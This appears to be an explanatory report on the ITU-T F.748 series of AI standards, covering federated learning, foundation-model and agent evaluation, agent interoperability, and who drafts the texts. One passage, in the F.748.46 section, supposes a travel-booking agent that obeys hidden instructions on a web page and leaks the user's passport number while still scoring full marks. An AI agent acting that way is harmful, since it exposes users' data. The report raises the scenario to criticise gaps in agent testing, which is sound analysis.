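The headings of F.748.24 prescribe no formula for the calculation, and the choice of formula can greatly change the result. Suppose a fraud model is right 50 per cent of the time without any of the networks' data. It reaches 80 per cent with data from A, from B, or from both, because their records are nearly identical. It reaches 70 per cent with C's data alone and 90 per cent when data from one or both of the others is added. One method is to remove one network at a time and see how much accuracy falls. C then gets credit for 10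 points, and A and B get none, since each can stand in for the other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each network adds over every possible order of joining, and it gives each of the three 13.3 points. But it requires a result for every combination of participants, which means seven trained models for three networks and over a million for 20, so in practice evaluators have to approximate it.

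The ledger is meant to make the contribution records trustworthy. It can show that nobody has altered a score since it was entered, but not that the score was correct or the underlying data genuine. ITU's *Federated Learning & Distributed AI* gives an example in which police, traffic authorities and car makers jointly train image-recognition and traffic-prediction models, with regulators as coordinators. The evaluation service "stores the exchanged training data in a DLT [distributed ledger technology] system". This fits federated learning if the stored data are model updates, but storing raw images would defeat the purpose, and a permanent ledger is a poor place for personal data that someone may later have a right to have deleted.

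### From the cloud to the edge, and without a centre

F.748.62, approved in December 2025, adds a layer of edge servers between the participants and the coordinator. Devices such as phones train the model and send their updates to a nearby edge server, which can combine them and send one result to the cloud. With 10,000 phones and 100 edge servers, the cloud would receive 100 updates in each round instead of 10,000. ITU's *Technical framework and requirements for device-edge-cloud collaborative federated machine learning* (2025) credits the design with better accuracy, scalability and balance of resources. Sending fewer updates to the cloud makes the system more scalable, but accuracy depends more on how the servers combine the updates, especially if phones in different areas hold very different data.

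The summary also describes the exchange of parameters as "ensuring privacy and compliance", which is an overstatement because updates can reveal private data. The edge servers are one more place where someone could inspect the updates. The supporting members are China Mobile, China Telecom, Beijing Jiaotong University and the equipment maker ZTE. Operators and their suppliers have an interest in a design that puts computing inside the network.

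F.748.84, by contrast, covers federated services in decentralized environments. One reason for interest in such services is the lack of trust among participants. ITU's *Requirement and framework of trustworthy federated machine learning based service* (2024) (F.748.35) also addresses this problem. SG16 announced the new item to four other study groups and to IEEE in April 2024 (ITU, 2024). China Unicom also contributed to this text, together with China Information Communication Technologies Group. Their September 2025 proposal changed clauses 6 and 7 less than a year before Consent, and is listed in ITU's *Functional architecture of federated machine learning based service in decentralized environments* (2025).

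SG21 gave its Consent to F.748.84 in July 2026, and ITU has very probably approved it since then. By 31 August, ITU had listed it in the F-series index, but not the two F.748 texts still awaiting approval under TAP. The index gives no approval date.

If participants exchange updates directly, no single coordinator can read them all or bring the service down by failing. But each participant may then see its neighbours' updates, and no one is well placed to notice if a participant sends bad ones. Three phone networks that distrust a common coordinator would therefore have to consider whether they trust each other more before choosing this design.

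## Later Recommendations and the organisations behind the series

After 2021 the series grew quickly and added many new subjects. ITU approved at least ten F.748 texts in March 2025, according to *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* and *ITU-T X.1752 (01/2022)*, two entries in the AI Standards Hub's British catalogue of AI standards. At least seven more followed that December. The table gives some examples.

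| Subject | Examples, with year of approval |
|---|---|
| Cloud platforms | F.748.17, model development (Consent in 2022); F.748.40, data annotation (2024); F.748.61, faster inference (2025) |
| Foundation models | F.748.44, benchmark criteria (2025); F.748.52, models that look up documents before answering (2025); F.748.78, computer clusters for large models (2025) |
| Agents and robots | F.748.46, evaluation of agents (2025); F.748.66, AI with a physical body (2025) |
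| Generated content | F.748.56, general framework (2025); F.748.64, platforms for "digital humans" (2025) |
| Industrial uses | F.748.39, maintenance of power grids (2026); F.748.75, tunnel inspection robots (2026); F.748.76, sounds of electrical equipment (2026) |

Many of the later texts describe what a type of product should do. F.748.76, a typical case, sets requirements for recording the sound of an electrical transformer, transmitting it and analysing it with an AI model. A transformer often sounds different when a part comes loose or starts to fail, so a power company can detect some faults this way. ITU (2026) calls the text a reference framework for remote monitoring, and a power company could use it as a checklist when buying such a system.

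Some of the texts overlap, including four on the assessment of foundation models. F.748.77 sets out a general workflow, F.748.44 covers benchmarks, F.748.74 covers models that handle several kinds of media, and F.748.85 covers vision. ITU approved F.748.77 nine months after F.748.44, so F.748.44 could not build on a finished version of the general workflow.

### The July 2026 meeting

SG21 met in Geneva from 6 to 17 July 2026, with 509 participants from 35 countries. It made decisions on 15 F.748 texts, which ITU (2026) lists.

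| Decision | Texts |
|---|---|
| Consent (AAP) | F.748.82, robustness training of visual models; .84, decentralized federated learning; .85, assessment of vision models; .86, preparation of multimedia data; .87, real-time sharpening of video and images; .88 and .89, knowledge bases for household robots; .90, knowledge engineering with foundation models; .91, large language model operators; .93, agent interoperability |
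| Determination (TAP) | F.748.83, visual inspection of power grids with federated learning; .92, communication libraries for distributed AI |
| Approval under TAP | F.748.39, .75 and .76 |

F.748.91 was in force by the end of August, according to ITU's *Requirements and evaluation metrics for large language model operators* (2026). The "operators" in the title are probably the basic calculations inside a model, such as matrix multiplication, rather than phone companies. ITU has very probably approved F.748.93 too, since its index included that text by the same date. The other eight had the same four-week last call, and most or all of them should have been approved by now.

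SG21 has moved its next full meeting forward to 19-30 April 2027, so the wait for a decision on F.748.83 and F.748.92 should be about nine months instead of a year. Approval isn't certain. H.862.9, a text from the digital health Question, was in the same consultation as F.748.39, F.748.75 and F.748.76, but the July meeting sent it back for more work.

Q5 also agreed to start ten new items and released a free AI tool that checks whether draft Recommendations follow ITU's editorial rules and suggests corrections. The tool could save editors a lot of time, but a draft that follows the rules can still describe a poor test.

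### F.748.44: benchmarks for foundation models

F.748.44 has requirements for six qualities of a foundation model: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The contents page of ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) also lists clauses on test data, methods and tools, and an appendix of use cases.

The text provides for automated and manual evaluation. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the test data include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. A program can mark multiple-choice answers against a key in seconds. People usually have to judge the quality of an essay or a summary, which is slow and expensive, and two judges may disagree. A careful tester would therefore have several people score each answer and report how often they agreed.

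No heading names a particular data set or a pass mark, so, as with F.748.11, results from different laboratories may not be comparable. Using the same public questions would make them comparable, but a model may have seen those questions in training and memorised the answers.

Robustness, which has its own clause, usually means that a model still works when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose Model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and Model B answers 86. The tester then rewords the questions without changing their meaning, and A gets 72 right while B gets 84. Despite its lower original score, B would probably serve real users better because they phrase their questions in many different ways.

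Safety has no clause of its own. A tester might count harmful answers under reliability, but that word more naturally means that answers are correct and consistent. F.748.77 does include security among its general criteria. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so if Chinese editors drafted that criterion, they may have had both in mind. A buyer would still need a test designed to find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

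### F.748.82: training visual models to be robust

F.748.44 covers measuring a model's robustness, and F.748.82 covers improving it. An image-recognition model can fail because of fog, a dirty lens, or small pixel changes that an attacker has chosen to mislead it. One common remedy is adversarial training. At each step, the developer's program searches for a small change to the image that makes the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model to give the right answer for the changed image. This takes much more computing than ordinary training and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, so a model trained against altered pixels may still fail in fog.

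The word "framework" in the title leaves room for several methods of robustness training. *Framework for the robustness training of visual model based on deep learning* (2026) lists the last minor changes, which Alibaba and CAICT proposed two weeks before the July meeting.

### F.748.46: evaluating AI agents

An AI agent pursues a task over several steps and can use tools such as a web browser. F.748.46 applies to agents built on large pre-trained models. The contents page of ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) divides their abilities into four groups: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution.

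Suppose a user forwards an invitation to a conference and asks an agent to book the trip for under 400 euros. The agent has to read the dates in the invitation (perception), decide to check trains before hotels (planning), keep track of the budget (memory) and make the bookings (execution). Testing these abilities separately helps a developer find the cause of a failure. If the agent spends 450 euros, it may have failed to retain the limit or added up the prices wrongly, and these faults need different fixes.

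Each group has its requirements and evaluation methods in the same clause, and an appendix gives formulae for common indicators. A typical indicator for agents is the share of tasks completed. A high score on short tests is a poor guide to performance on long tasks, because errors can build up. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects them.

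F.748.46 has no heading for safety, security or robustness. This gap is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can spend money or delete files. If a web page contained hidden instructions, the booking agent could complete its task and also send the user's passport number to a fraudulent site. It would still get full marks on a test that counted only completed bookings. The evaluation methods may cover some of these risks under execution, but a buyer should not assume so.

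### F.748.93: connecting agents to each other

F.748.93 is meant to let agents from different makers work together through a common format. Each system then needs only one adapter, whereas connecting ten systems pair by pair would take 45 connections.

ITU's *AI Agents* describes the method as "unified task and message objects". In the travel example, the user's agent could find a hotel's agent and send it a task object with the dates and price limit. The hotel's agent could reply with a message asking whether the guest wants breakfast, and later mark the task as complete. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, also uses tasks and messages, so developers already had an alternative when SG21 took up the subject.

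The summary in ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025), written before Consent, lists three areas: foundational elements, interoperability technologies and agent applications. It does not mention tests, and neither does the final title, "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability". A maker could test whether two agents exchange a task correctly, but F.748.93 apparently does not specify such a test, so others would have to design it.

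The summary mentions a "secure multi-agent ecosystem" as a goal. For that, the hotel's agent would need to know who sent a task and whether the sender may spend the user's money. Rules for this might come under the foundational elements, though the summary does not name identity, permissions or robustness among the areas covered. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ITU is setting up a separate focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control. Focus groups prepare material for standards but do not approve Recommendations.

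SG21 also informed Study Group 17, which is responsible for security, about F.748.93. In August 2026 a Ukrainian company, Management Company Elixir, drafted a reply for Study Group 17 to consider, *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026). At least one member outside China therefore took an interest in the text, though only after SG21 had given its Consent.

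The work went unusually fast. CAICT and a research institute in Nanjing proposed the item in September 2025, and the work programme planned to finish it in December 2027, but SG21 gave its Consent 17 months before that date. The drafters may have had material to build on. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that China released seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves, find each other, collaborate and use tools. These standards and the ITU-T item cover similar subjects, but this does not show that the texts share any wording.

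### Editors and supporting members

The work programme lists each text's editors but usually not their employers. The table adds employers from the July 2026 meeting report for editors whose names also appear there.

| Text | Editors | Supporting members |
|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang (CAICT), Qing Liu (China Telecom) | None listed |
| F.748.46 | Xiaofei Dong (CAICT), Xueqiang Zhang (Nanjing institute), Yue Meng, Siqi Wu, Yuntao Wang (CAICT), Xiaoou Liu | China's industry ministry (MIIT), Nanjing Research Institute of Next-generation Artificial Intelligence, China Telecom |
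| F.748.93 | Feng Cao (CAICT), Xiaofei Dong (CAICT), Gege Qi, Da Yu | Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba, ZTE |

All the organisations in the table are Chinese. The supporting-members field does not reliably show who did the work. It is blank for F.748.11, F.748.12, F.748.13 and F.748.44, and for F.748.93 it omits CAICT, which helped to propose the text and employs at least two of the editors.

The organisations behind the ten new Q5 items from July 2026 are easier to identify because the meeting report names nearly every editor's organisation. Chinese editors lead eight of the items, and CAICT has at least one editor on each of the eight. The other two, on trustworthy multimedia in public digital services and on fighting forest fires, have only Brazilian editors, from the telecommunication regulator Anatel and the University of Brasília. Of the 44 editor places across the ten items, CAICT holds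 17, other Chinese organisations 17, and the Brazilians ten.

### Leadership posts

Noah Luo of Huawei chairs SG21. Its 11 vice-chairs come from Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Sweden, Tunisia, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uzbekistan. Some work for governments and others for companies, including Ericsson and Nokia.

The leaders closer to the drafting are a less varied group. Q5 belongs to a working party with two co-chairs, Justin Ridge of Nokia and Yuan Zhang of China Telecom. The three contacts for Q5's October 2026 meeting were Yuntao Wang of CAICT, Qing Liu of China Telecom and Yuwei Wang of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yuntao Wang also edited F.748.44 and F.748.46 and is an editor of three of the ten new items. An expert in that position probably has more influence on an F.748 text than most of the vice-chairs.

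### The dispute over Chinese influence

The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. It said developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. One worry is that a company could write a standard to suit its own products, then sell them to governments that have adopted it. Another is that the standard could spread a form of surveillance that many people object to.

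Those facial recognition standards are not part of F.748. In SG21, video surveillance belongs mainly to Question 7, where Dahua employees edit two of the seven work items started in July 2026. The concern about who writes the texts also applies to F.748, but a method for benchmarking chips raises far fewer human rights questions than a specification for recognising faces.

The F.748 records mostly support the usual reply that ITU is open to members from every country and that Chinese organisations have more influence because they do more of the work. Brazil got two items accepted in one meeting. *Proposed updates in clauses 6 and 7* (2023), from South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, addressed the robustness of training in a federated learning draft. Western companies are also active in SG21 when they care about the subject. The employers named on the new items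 in Question 6, which covers video and signal coding, include Apple, Dolby, Intel and Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, and none is Chinese. These companies know how to take part in ITU standards work, so their absence from the new Question 5 items looks like a choice. They may prefer to work on AI standards elsewhere, such as in MLCommons.

Open membership does not remove the concern, because members who take no part in drafting have only a few weeks to object in the last call, and they seem to do so rarely. ITU reports that F.748.44 and F.748.46 both passed unchanged, so their drafters decided nearly everything in them. A government that adopts one because it comes from the United Nations may not realise how few organisations wrote it.

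Chinese authorship also doesn't mean that a text favours Chinese products. CAICT's tasks for F.748.11 used several accuracy targets that match those of MLPerf, an American-led benchmark, and the headings of F.748.44 would suit a model from any country. Commercial interests are easier to see in F.748.92, on software that lets chips on different platforms exchange data. Such software could make it easier to combine chips from several makers, which would help any customer who wants to avoid depending on one supplier, and particularly Chinese companies that cannot freely buy NVIDIA's best chips. Comparing the task and message formats in F.748.93 with the agent products of its four supporters, Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE, would help show whether they gained an advantage. They would have gained one if their products already used those formats and competitors had to rewrite theirs.
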